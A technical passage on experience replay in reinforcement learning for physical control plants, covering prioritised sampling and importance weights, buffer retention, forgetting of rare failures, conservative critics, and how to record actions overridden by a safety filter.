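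The rules also helped a Q-learning method and a policy-gradient method that uses ρ directly. In a simulated flow problem, a body had to hold its place in the wake of a moving cylinder using only a few sensors. DDPG with ordinary replay used a lot of control effort, while DDPG with the two rules learned to stay within bounds faster than any other combination.

Slower policy change is desirable on a breakable plant, but the first rule also stops the critic from training on dangerous actions once the policy has learned to avoid them. The rule excludes far-policy actions, which are those the current policy is unlikely to repeat. The pushes that drop the pole become far-policy when the learner stops making them.

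*CUER* (Yenicesu, Mutlu and colleagues, 2024) addressed policy mismatch by countering the advantage that old transitions have in a growing buffer. A new transition starts with a priority equal to the batch size, and that priority drops by one each time the learner uses it. New transitions therefore get most of their use early, and the total number of uses evens out across transitions. The method improved on existing samplers in almost every simulated control task tested.

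### Prioritised replay

Most stored steps on a well-controlled cart are nearly identical, and the critic already predicts them well. *Prioritised replay* trains more often on transitions that the critic predicts badly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) motivated the method with an artificial task in which one wrong action ends the episode and only the last of n correct actions earns a reward. A random sequence of actions succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or one in 65,536 for n = 16, so the one useful transition is stored among many failures. Choosing transitions in the ideal order made learning exponentially faster than drawing them uniformly.

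The ideal order is unknown in practice, so the method uses the size of the temporal-difference error δ as a substitute. Always replaying the largest error would concentrate training on a few transitions and on noise. Schaul and colleagues instead gave every stored transition i a probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α,

where pᵢ is its priority. The *proportional* version sets pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, with a small constant ε so that no transition drops out completely. The *rank-based* version sets pᵢ = 1/rank(i), where the transition with the largest error has rank 1. The exponent α controls the strength of the preference, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling.

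With the recommended α of 0.6 in the proportional version, an error 100 times as large makes a transition about 16 times as likely to enter a batch. In the rank-based version with α = 0.7 and 10,000 stored transitions, the top transition accounts for about 2% of draws, 200 times its share under uniform sampling. The learner gives new transitions the highest priority so that it uses each at least once. It recalculates a priority only when it replays the transition, so most priorities are out of date.

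To correct for the uneven draw, the learner multiplies each transition's error by an importance weight

wᵢ = (1 / (C × P(i)))^β,

where C is the number of stored transitions. This weight corrects for how often the sampler chose a transition, whereas ρ corrects for how likely a policy was to choose an action. With β = 0 there is no correction. With β = 1 the top-ranked transition above gets a weight of 1/200. Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 by the end of training. They also divide all weights by the largest one, so that weighting can only shrink an update.

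At β = 1 the correction cancels the preference on average. If gᵢ is the update that transition i would cause, the expected update is

Σ P(i) × wᵢ × gᵢ = Σ P(i) × gᵢ / (C × P(i)) = (1/C) Σ gᵢ,

which is the uniform average. What remains is a difference in step size. The learner approaches a surprising transition through many small updates, recalculating the error each time, instead of one large jump. Schaul and colleagues count this as an advantage in neural networks, where large steps can be disruptive. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, found that full weights made training with their own non-uniform sampler match uniform sampling, and dropped the weights for that reason.

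### When the weights are needed

Whether dropping them is safe depends on where the error comes from. Suppose a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so it is slightly better on average than a safe action that always pays 0.4. The buffer holds 1,000 tries of the risky action, with ten failures among them. The failures surprise the critic, and the sampler replays each of them ten times as often as each success. The critic's estimate moves towards the average of what it sees:

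(990 × 1 − 10 × 10 × 50) / (990 + 10 × 10) = −3.7.

The learner now prefers the safe action, although the plant has not changed. Weighting each failure by one tenth restores the estimate to 0.49.

| Replays of each failure | β | Relative weight of a failure | Estimate | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as a success | – | 1 | 0.49 | Risky |
| Ten times as often | 0 | 1 | −3.68 | Safe |
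| Ten times as often | 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.58 | Safe |
| Ten times as often | 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 | Risky |

Partial correction leaves the preference reversed here until β reaches about 0.93. Schaul and colleagues accept some bias early on because they expect correct averages to matter most near the end of training. A controller that never stops learning has no such end, so its designer has to choose between full correction and a lasting bias. Some designers may want a bias towards caution, but they should choose its size deliberately rather than leave it to the critic's errors.

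According to De Bruin and colleagues, a sampler can favour some states and actions without correction as long as its samples still represent the plant's transitions and rewards accurately. Replaying every try of the risky action ten times as often, successes and failures alike, would leave its mean at 0.49. The distortion arises when the sampler favours particular *outcomes* of the same action. Sampling by temporal-difference error does this whenever the plant's behaviour is partly random, because rare outcomes produce large errors however well the critic has learned.

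The other source of error is the network's imperfect fit. Extra replay of badly fitted states makes accuracy more even across the state space, and the weights would undo that. An even fit helps a cart that must recover from unusual positions, so its designer may drop the weights, but a cart that always starts upright in the middle of its track needs accuracy most around the states it usually visits. δ mixes both kinds of error, and the learner cannot separate out the part due to chance.

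De Bruin and colleagues tested this on two simulated plants, a pendulum that a weak motor must swing upright and a steel ball that four electromagnets must position. Without noise, prioritised replay mainly made learning faster on the pendulum. With noise in the sensors and motors, it was consistently worse than uniform sampling on both plants. On the pendulum, they confirmed that the sampler was selecting noisier transitions. Importance weights helped significantly only where prioritisation had hurt performance, and even then they did not make it clearly better than uniform sampling.

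### Evidence from continuous control

Prioritised replay became known for beating uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Saxena and Scheinker report that uniform sampling is still the default in methods for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces. Robot systems that don't sample uniformly tend to use a fixed mixture, such as the half-and-half batches in SERL, rather than give each transition a priority.

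In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) studied when prioritised replay helps. In a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the end, all prioritised methods learned to predict values faster than uniform replay when the learner kept a separate table entry for each state. With a neural network the advantage shrank, and the simplest method's predictions got worse before they improved, because it replayed the rewarding transition so often that the network raised its estimates for other states too. When the learner also had to choose actions, no prioritised method beat uniform replay in the chain. None improved learning speed in four other tasks (100 runs per method), which included balancing a pole on a cart.

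The same study tested priorities based on the expected error, which averages out chance outcomes. This made the simple version less sensitive to noisy rewards but still did not beat uniform replay in control, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. The only hint of a safety benefit came from a gridworld with a penalty for falling off a cliff, where learners with uniform replay occasionally collapsed late in training and those with expected-error priorities seemed to do so less often.

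In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that prioritizing transitions with large temporal-difference errors can harm the separate policy network that continuous control requires. A large error can mean that the critic is badly wrong about a state or the one after it. The critic should train on such transitions, but a policy trained on them would be relying on the critic's estimates where they are least reliable. The researchers therefore train the policy on transitions with small errors, while both networks share some uniformly drawn data, and report large gains.

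*Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues, 2025) also trains the critic and the policy on separate batches. For the policy, it draws a few random candidate batches and uses the one whose stored actions best match the current policy. Over ten runs on each of six simulated tasks, ordinary prioritised replay beat uniform replay on two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, but did not produce a useful policy for a two-legged walker or a lunar lander. With separate batches, the learner succeeded on all six tasks, whether the critic's batches were prioritised or uniform. The main comparison somewhat favours this method because it uses the number of candidates that worked best on each task.

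Computing time also matters on a real plant. A cart running at 50 steps a second allows 20 milliseconds per step. In these experiments, one environment step with its training took about 6 milliseconds with uniform replay, 14 with prioritised replay and 19 with two candidate batches.

Saxena and Scheinker score each transition by how unusual it is among the stored data, instead of using the critic's errors. In a gridworld, they took the state coordinate with the most extreme outliers and drew part of each batch from the 10% of transitions that lay furthest out on that coordinate. The score depends on the state but not on the reward or the next state, so it meets de Bruin's condition for dropping the weights. In a second test, a simulated arm had to push a disc to a goal, and in 35 of 985 recorded episodes the disc had to go around an obstacle. Scoring single transitions did not help because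 no single coordinate revealed the detour, but it did help to score 24-step stretches by the disc's position relative to its goal.

| Sampling | Success in the gridworld's rare region | Success at pushing around the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88% | 49% |
| Prioritised replay | 89% | 51% |
| Best sampler based on unusual data | 99% | 69% |
| Half of each batch from labelled rare cases | 99% | 74% |

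In the gridworld, the samplers that did best in the rare region roughly doubled or tripled value errors in the common region, though the policy still succeeded there. Both tests used a fixed set of recorded data, so they do not show how such a sampler behaves while a controller is learning on a plant. *An Empirical Study of Non-Uniform Sampling in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* reports that the right choice of sampler can make continuous control less sensitive to its settings. Uniform sampling remains the sensible starting point for a new plant. The case for a different sampler is strongest when an engineer knows which situations are rare and can recognise them without relying on the critic.

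### States that are not in the buffer

Every method so far changes only how much each transition already in the buffer counts. If the buffer holds only 100 tries of the risky action, there is a 37% chance that none of them failed. The estimate is then 1, and reweighting can't correct it because the buffer contains no failures of that action. Reweighting also can't correct estimates for the left end of the track if the cart has never been there.

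Sampling bias can get worse as the policy improves, because near-identical transitions from normal operation fill the buffer and new data eventually overwrites the few records of unusual states. A sampler can replay those records more often while they are in the buffer, but it doesn't affect which ones the buffer keeps.

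## Which transitions a full buffer keeps and which states it stops covering

According to Cao and colleagues, replay prevents a learner from forgetting what it already knows. It can do this only while the buffer still contains the relevant transitions. A cart that runs for a day at 50 steps a second produces 4.3 million transitions, so even a buffer with room for a million has to discard most of them. *Retention* is the choice of which transitions to keep when a full buffer receives new ones.

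De Bruin and colleagues distinguish retention from sampling by when a transition has to be useful. Sampling selects transitions that can teach the learner something now, while retention requires predicting which ones will be useful later. A sampler that skips a transition today can still draw it tomorrow. Once new data has overwritten the transition, a similar one can only come from running the plant again, which would require another fall if the transition recorded one.

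### The pendulum and the steel ball

A full buffer usually overwrites its oldest transition first. De Bruin and colleagues tested this rule with DDPG on their simulated pendulum and steel ball, using four-second episodes with 50 steps a second. The pendulum has to swing one way to gather momentum and then the other way to come upright. The ball, in the magnetic task, has to reach a fixed point on a track and stay there. Random exploration started strong, but they cut it to 10% of that level by episode 500 because sustained exploration would wear out a real machine. They ran 50 trials per condition and scored each controller on a scale where 0 is a random controller and 1 is a near-optimal one computed from a full model of the plant.

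One learner kept all 400,000 transitions and used prioritised sampling, while the other kept only the most recent 10,000 and sampled them uniformly. On the pendulum, the learner that kept everything very reliably reached a near-optimal policy, while the one with recent data got worse as exploration declined. On the magnetic task the result was the opposite, and keeping everything significantly limited final performance.

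This comparison changed the retention rule and the sampler together. When de Bruin and colleagues later combined each retention rule with each sampler, performance depended mainly on the retention rule and the buffer's size.

### Why the two plants need different data

One pendulum run shows how a learner trained on recent data can lose a skill even though the pendulum does not change. At episode 100 the buffer still held varied data from early exploration, and the policy could swing the pendulum up both clockwise and anticlockwise, though it favoured one direction. It kept to that direction for the next 300 episodes, and the buffer filled with near-identical swings. By episode 390 the policy could no longer swing up the other way. Both directions earn the same reward, so the preference can easily flip. When it flipped several times in quick succession, the contents of the buffer changed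 rapidly, and the critic had to estimate the value of states it had not trained on for a long time. By episode 507 the policy could not balance the pendulum at all.

In the magnetic task, the force on the ball varies sharply with its position, so the networks must be very accurate around the states that the current policy visits. Fitting old data from other states reduces that accuracy. A policy network with more than 40 times as many parameters learned better from the full record than the small one did, but both sizes learned better still from recent data.

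De Bruin and colleagues confirmed the role of variety by replacing the state or action in some transitions with a random one before storing them. They used the simulator to work out what would have followed. On the pendulum, either change made learning much more stable, especially with small buffers. On the magnetic task, random states did significant harm, while the right proportion of random actions in real states helped slightly. Each magnet's force is proportional to the controller's action, so the networks can generalise across actions more easily than across positions.

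The age of the artificial transitions mattered much less. Leaving them in the buffer for longer made no visible difference on the magnetic task. On the pendulum, it hurt only when the transitions combined random actions with states from an older policy.

The control rate also changes what the buffer should hold. At 200 steps a second, the learner that kept recent data became the worst on the magnetic task, while keeping everything worked well. A buffer of 10,000 steps covered only 50 seconds. Each action also lasted five milliseconds and had so little effect that the learner needed varied actions to tell good ones from bad. Storing only a share of the steps made up for part of the loss. Engineers should therefore retest their retention rule after changing the control rate.

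### Other rules for overwriting

*Reservoir sampling* gives every transition so far the same chance of being in the buffer. When transition number i reaches a full buffer of capacity C, the learner stores it with probability C/i, in place of a transition chosen at random. A transition from step t therefore enters with probability C/t and survives a later step j with probability 1 − (C/j) × (1/C) = (j − 1)/j. By step i, its chance of being in the buffer is

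C/t × t/(t + 1) × … × (i − 1)/i = C/i.

After 400,000 steps, each transition has a 2.5% chance of being in a reservoir of 10,000. About 2,500 of the reservoir's transitions come from the first 500 episodes, before exploration reached its minimum, while a buffer of recent data contains none of these. On the pendulum, the reservoir did as well as a buffer 40 times its size.

Panahi and colleagues had much less success with it. In their ball-and-maze task, they trained an agent with a buffer of 10,000, then replaced that buffer with 100 recent transitions and a reservoir of 900. Over 100 trials, performance fell and the errors in the critic's targets kept growing. A reservoir breaks up the sequence of steps, as keeping only every tenth transition does. Panahi and colleagues note that this may do no harm when the buffer contains similar states. Ten thousand transitions cover a pendulum's angle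 and velocity densely enough to include similar states, whereas 900 leave many gaps in a maze.

De Bruin and colleagues also tested two rules that judge each transition's usefulness. One tends to overwrite the transitions with the smallest temporal-difference errors. It worked well on six further simulated plants without noise, but it discards data from regions the critic predicts accurately. If those predictions later deteriorate, the data needed to repair them is gone. The rule is also poor at preserving records of falls, because a fall has a fixed target of 0, so the critic can learn it quickly and the error becomes small.

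The other rule keeps the transitions whose actions differed most from those the policy would have taken without exploration. It suits machines on which exploration becomes too costly to continue.

| What the rule overwrites | Where it did well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest transition | Magnetic task at 50 steps a second | Loses variety as exploration declines |
| Nothing | Pendulum, and both tasks at higher control rates | Needs memory and can limit accuracy |
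| A random transition (reservoir) | Pendulum, and magnetic task at 200 steps a second | Suffers most when the buffer is too small |
| Small temporal-difference errors | Six noise-free plants | Discards whatever the critic currently predicts well |
| Little exploration | Magnetic task at 200 steps a second | Can slow learning and limit final performance |

Exploration stayed constant on the six additional plants, where the oldest-first rule and the reservoir gave similar results. This supports the explanation that declining exploration makes a buffer of recent data risky.

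De Bruin and colleagues advise starting with as large a buffer as possible. If learning levels off early, they suggest reducing the capacity to roughly the number of steps needed to reach 90% of the final performance. This gave a capacity of 84,000 for the magnetic task, which further tuning reduced to 42,000. The rule requires a final performance level, which a continual learner may never reach. Which experiences the buffer keeps also matters. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a reservoir and a recent-data buffer of equal size performed differently after a plant changed.

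### How a safer policy can lose its record of danger

All these experiments measured reward. The argument that retention also matters for safety has four steps:

1. As a policy becomes safer, it visits fewer dangerous states.
2. A buffer that overwrites its oldest transitions then loses its records of those states.
3. The critic's values for those states drift, because no update corrects them.
4. The policy may then return to danger.

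Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) make a similar argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, a study of a simulated four-legged robot. They warn that a network trained to predict falls can forget earlier kinds of failure as falls become rare, so they keep a separate store of unsafe transitions. Their ablation varies how far ahead the network predicts, so it does not measure how much that store contributes.

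A safer policy visits fewer dangerous states almost by definition, but a policy that earns more reward isn't always safer. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, so it works nearer to cutting the customer as it improves. Such a policy may keep supplying the buffer with near-accidents.

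Simple counting explains the loss of old records. If falls occur at random, the chance that a buffer of 10,000 transitions contains no fall depends on how often falls occur.

| Average steps between falls | Time between falls at 50 steps a second | Chance that the buffer contains no fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | Below 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 37% |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 90% |

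A cart that still falls every half hour is far from safe, but its buffer usually contains no example of a fall.

Lipton and colleagues argue that even a learner that keeps every transition can come to replay dangerous ones rarely if it samples uniformly. Suppose the first 100,000 transitions include 1,000 dangerous ones and no more follow. With batches of 32, the learner at first replays a dangerous transition about once every three batches. After 10 million steps, or about 56 hours, it replays one about every 313 batches. De Bruin and colleagues stopped training after 400,000 steps, when a quarter of the full record still came from the first 500 episodes. Their good results on the pendulum therefore don't show that keeping a full record would protect a controller that runs for months.

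Whether values drift depends on how the critic stores them. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, an entry changes only when it is updated. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so training on one state changes the values of others. Panahi and colleagues expect a value that no update corrects to end up close to the values of nearby states. On a well-controlled cart, this drift is dangerous because it would be upward. A pole that leans at 0.7 and is swinging outward fast may be beyond saving, but nearly all the states left in the buffer are worth close to 100, so the critic would come to overvalue the failing state. Downward drift would only make the policy too cautious.

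A state whose value the critic badly overestimates does no harm until the plant reaches it. The high estimate may lead the policy to steer towards that state, or a disturbance may push the plant there after the policy has forgotten how to recover, as it forgot one of its swings on the pendulum. New failures then enter the buffer, the critic corrects its values, and the cycle can begin again. Each correction requires a crash on a physical plant, whereas in a simulator it only takes a few episodes.

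*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) documents such a cycle in a network that learns from demonstrations which states to avoid. At iteration 18 the network had learned a constraint. By iteration 26 the policy closely resembled the demonstrations, and the network had lost part of that constraint. By iteration 30 the policy was violating it. The cause differs somewhat from the one above. The network was trained to treat the policy's states as forbidden and the demonstrated states as allowed, which became contradictory once the two sets were nearly the same. The proposed remedy is to keep replaying points from the forbidden areas.

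### Agents that repeat their catastrophes

Lipton and colleagues built a simple test called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so being higher up earns a higher reward, but the player dies if it goes past either end. A good policy needs only a threshold above which it always moves left. A deep Q-network quickly found a good policy, but as training continued it collapsed into always moving right. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, it settled into a constant rate of failures.

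The researchers blame forgetting, and say that large penalties for catastrophes don't help once those catastrophes have left the buffer. However, their experiments don't isolate the effect of retention. When they replayed catastrophic states more often, the learner did no better than the ordinary network, so losing the records of catastrophes can't be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that the learner also needs information about the states leading up to a catastrophe.

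Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network F(s) to estimate the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. Half of its training examples come from a permanent record of states that preceded catastrophes and half from safe states. The critic's target then becomes

ordinary target − λ × F(s′),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker, a danger estimate of 0.3 lowers a target of 70.3 to 58.3.

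On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On the cart-pole task, the method also far outperformed the ordinary network, but only with a long enough fear radius. With a short radius, some agents kept failing because the fear model F rose above zero only in the last five steps, which at 50 steps a second left a tenth of a second, too late to keep the pole from falling. The researchers settled on a radius of 20 steps.

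The penalty affects only the transitions that the learner replays. If the ordinary buffer no longer contains states close to a fall, F has to give some warning in the milder states that the policy still visits. This may be another reason why the longer radius worked better. In the more successful cart runs, F was often between 0.1 and 0.5. However, Ju and colleagues got the best compromise on their four-legged robot by predicting falls only half a second ahead. Predicting a full second ahead tended to make the system overcautious, which reduced its reward and sometimes its success rate.

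Lipton and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then adding the penalty from a perfect fear model lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With the same λ and ε = 0.05, the limit is 2, which is no restriction on a scale from 0 to 1. The result therefore gives little assurance for a plant that must work close to its limits.

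The theorem also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes. In the video game Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear earned more points but lost lives about as often as agents without it. In Asteroids, they earned more points and lost fewer lives.

### Values for actions that the buffer lacks

Gaps in the buffer also affect the values of states it still contains, because the critic has to extrapolate whenever a target uses an action the buffer lacks. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trace it to missing data, too few samples of random outcomes, and training that gives most weight to situations the current policy seldom meets.

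Suppose the cart moves to a state in which the pole leans to the right, and three pushes are possible.

| Push | True value | Tries in the buffer | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 400 | 60 |
| None | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The critic has learned that pushing left works well when the pole leans left, and it wrongly gives pushing left a high value in the present state too. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the target for the previous action is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4.

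If the estimate for the left push had been 30, the policy would have chosen the right push and the target would have been correct. If 30 and 80 are equally likely, the average target is 70.3. Maximisation therefore turns errors in both directions into a tendency to overestimate. This can happen without a network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that even a table can contain an untried action whose random starting value is the highest.

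In a network, the error can also grow. Suppose shared weights keep the estimate for the left push 5% above the estimate for the previous action. Each full update then changes the previous action's estimate Q to

1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q.

Starting from 80, the estimate passes 100 after five updates, although no policy on the cart can earn a return above 100. It then keeps rising without limit because 0.99 × 1.05 is greater than 1.

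Fujimoto and colleagues observed such divergence on a simulated hopping robot. One DDPG agent controlled the robot while a second DDPG agent trained on the same buffer without ever acting. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Only the active agent could try the actions it overrated and learn from the result.

The passive agent also failed when it learned from a million of an expert's transitions. It soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged. This matters for a safe plant because the buffer of a well-controlled cart increasingly resembles an expert's data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar problem on Atari games. When the data had little variety, algorithms that did not account for extrapolation error performed worse than the policy that collected the data.

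To correct the error this way, the learner has to push the cart left, drop the pole and store the result. If the buffer later discards that result, the learner may have to drop the pole again. A safety system that blocks the push prevents both the fall and the correction.

### Conservative critics and their cost

Researchers who train controllers entirely from recorded data cannot test an action by trying it, so they restrict the critic or the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues let the policy choose only actions similar to those in the data. In the example, this rules out the left push, and the target returns to 60.4. In all their tests, their method matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. They also prove that, for plants without randomness, a tabular version does at least as well as that policy from any state in the data if the recorded sequences are complete.

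Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) took another route in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic minimises

α × (E[Q(s, a) for actions drawn from m] − E[Q(s, a) for stored actions]) + ½ E[δ²],

where δ is the temporal-difference error and m is a distribution that favours actions with high estimates. The first part lowers the values of attractive actions and raises those of actions in the data. The weight α, unrelated to the exponent in prioritised replay, sets how conservative the critic is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as a common range.

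For a critic with a separate entry for every action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × (m(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1),

where b is the share of the stored tries in state s that used action a. The formula does not apply to the left push, because its share is zero. No data support its value, so the penalty lowers it until it is no longer the highest. If m then selects only the highest estimate, the right push has m = 1 and b = 0.8. With α = 5 its value becomes 60 − 5 × 0.25 = 58.75, slightly below the truth. The value of no push rises from 20 to 25, because m is zero there. This matches a theorem by Kumar and colleagues. With a large enough α, the average value under the policy that m represents is, with high probability, no higher than the true value, although the values of individual actions may be too high.

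The penalty causes trouble when the best action is rare in the data. Suppose the earlier policy pushed right only 5% of the time in this state and otherwise did nothing.

| Share of right pushes in the data | α | Estimated value of pushing right (true value 60) | Estimated value of no push (true value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 58.75 | 25 |
| 5% | 1 | 41 | 21 |
| 5% | 5 | 22 | 22 |

In the last row, the critic no longer distinguishes between doing nothing and the push that saves the pole. The lower α preserves the right choice here, but it protects less against overestimation when the data are noisy.

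Published results show the same difficulty. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning performed worse on two simulated robots as the share of random data rose. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names excessive pessimism as a main limitation of such methods and notes that conservative Q-learning is highly sensitive to α. It reports that its own version, which uses multi-step returns, gets better results on a standard set of recorded control tasks across a wide range of α. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the explicit penalty.

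Pessimism also conflicts with learning on a running plant. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learners that can collect new data usually raise their estimates for uncertain actions to encourage trying them. Pessimistic learners lower these estimates and avoid poorly covered regions, even when the true value there is high. On the cart, this reduces risky experiments, but it may also prevent the learner from discovering a stronger recovery push that would later keep the pole from falling.

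A conservative critic does not stop the agent from forgetting dangerous states either. Kumar and colleagues apply their penalty only in states that the data contain, because the critic's updates use values for unseen actions in those states but not for unseen states. They acknowledge that the finished policy may still encounter unfamiliar states when it runs. If the buffer has discarded every transition in which the pole leans far, the penalty no longer acts directly on those states, and their values can drift as before.

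A critic trained to estimate safety instead of reward can have the same gaps. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes one whose buffer contained only actions from a policy whose sole objective was to avoid failure. Such a critic can estimate how well that policy will stay safe, but its training data includes few of the task actions that a safety filter must evaluate, such as a robot dragging a bag along a table. A conservative penalty would make the filter more cautious, but the filter could then block harmless actions because they are unfamiliar.

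## What to store when a backup controller overrides the learner

Suppose the pole leans to the right and the learner proposes a hard push to the left, which would make the pole fall. The backup controller overrides the learner and pushes the cart to the right. The pole stays up, and the step earns its reward of 1. The transition stored in the buffer can record either a, the action the learner proposed, or ã, the action the plant received. This choice determines what the critic learns from the intervention.

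### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts safety systems by how they change the learner's action. All of these systems need a model of the plant to verify which actions are safe. An action is safe if some later sequence of actions can still keep the plant within its limits.

Suppose the motor can push with any force from −10 to 10 newtons, where negative forces point left. The pole is leaning right, so only forces from 2 to 10 newtons are safe, but the learner proposes −8.

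- *Replacement* discards the proposal and executes another safe action. This can be a random one or the choice of a backup controller, which might push with 6.
- *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal, which is 2.
- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the learner chooses. If the only choices are left, none and right, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, then masking the left push raises the other two to 0.4 and 0.6.

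When the actions form a short list, masking avoids the storage problem because the plant always receives the action the learner chose. It also keeps untried, overrated actions out of Q-learning targets, because each target uses the best value among the safe actions only. The learner must then know which actions were safe in every stored next state. Masking is harder with continuous forces. Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the full range of actions into the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. When a pole is about to fall, all the safe pushes may be in one direction, in which case the formula does not apply.

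The type of intervention also affects the buffer's coverage. Projection fills the buffer with actions at the edge of the safe range, and a backup controller fills it with the actions that controller tends to choose. Random replacement spreads the data more evenly. Krasowski and colleagues also found that projecting an action to the edge often leaves a smaller safe range for the next step. For example, a push of 2 barely keeps the pole from falling, so the next push may have to be much harder.

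### Four records of the same step

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of storing an intervention. In each, r and s′ are the reward and next state that followed the executed action, and p is a penalty for needing the intervention.

| Record | Stored transition |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, a, r, s′) |
| Proposed action with penalty | (s, a, r − p, s′) |
| Executed action | (s, ã, r, s′) |
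| Both | (s, a, r − p, s′) and (s, ã, r, s′) |

When the safety system does not intervene, a and ã are the same, there is no penalty, and all four methods store the same transition.

Consider again the critic that overrated an untried left push at 80 while correctly valuing the right push at 60. The backup controller pushes right, and the next state is worth 59.6, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 59.6 = 60. If p is 10 and the critic fits each stored transition exactly, its estimates become:

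| Record | Left push | Right push | Learner's next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Proposed action with penalty | 50 | 60 | Right |
| Executed action | 80 | 60 | Left |
| Both | 50 | 60 | Right |

Storing the learner's proposed action pairs the left push with an outcome that the backup controller's right push produced. Without the backup controller, the left push would drop the pole and have a value of 0.

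Storing the executed action accurately records what happened on the plant, but it does not show that the safety system rejected the left push. The learner's estimate for the left push stays at 80, so it proposes that push again, and the buffer gains another example of the right push. Updates to shared weights may change this estimate, but not reliably in the correct direction.

A penalty supplies the missing information, but it has to be large enough. Suppose the only safe push the learner has found so far is a clumsy one worth 45. With a penalty of 10, proposing the left push triggers the backup controller and is worth 60 − 10 = 50, so the learner still gains by causing an intervention. The penalty has to exceed 15 before the learner's own push is worth more. Storing both actions also helps, because the critic then learns the value of the backup controller's push and the learner can start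 to propose it.

Remedies for policy mismatch can also exclude corrected transitions that the learner still needs. The current policy would often be unlikely to choose the backup controller's action, so the rule of Novati and Koumoutsakos could keep those transitions out of training.

### When the proposed action is a valid record

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic assigns outcomes to actions that the plant never received. However, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that training on the proposed action can also be correct. They treat the safety system, or *filter*, as part of the plant. If the filter turns a proposal a in state s into f(s, a), the learner faces a plant with

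P_f(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, f(s, a)) and r_f(s, a) = r(s, f(s, a)),

where P gives the probability of each next state. On this combined plant, proposing −8 really does lead to the state that followed the safe push. Q(s, a) then means the return from *requesting* an action, with the filter deciding what to execute.

Oh and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems is also guaranteed to converge on the filtered plant. The best policy found there, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In their simulated tests, the filtered learners had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered learners.

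The proof requires a filter that intervenes only when an action would take the plant out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. It also assumes that the plant and the filter don't change over time and that the filter stays on after training. The value of 60 for requesting a left push is therefore correct while the backup controller is running and badly wrong once someone switches it off. Redesigning the filter also makes old records of proposed actions misleading, though records of executed actions remain accurate.

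Some backup controllers keep control for a fixed time after they take over, so the same proposed action in the same state has different results depending on whether a takeover is already under way. To make the records consistent, the stored state would have to include the time remaining until the learner regains control.

Even when the critic is trained on executed actions, its target includes a value for the policy's next action, a′ = π(s′). If a′ is unsafe, the plant never receives it, so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate its value. A consistent target would use f(s′, a′), the action the filter would send to the plant. This requires running the filter on stored states during training, which can be slow if the filter solves an optimisation problem each time.

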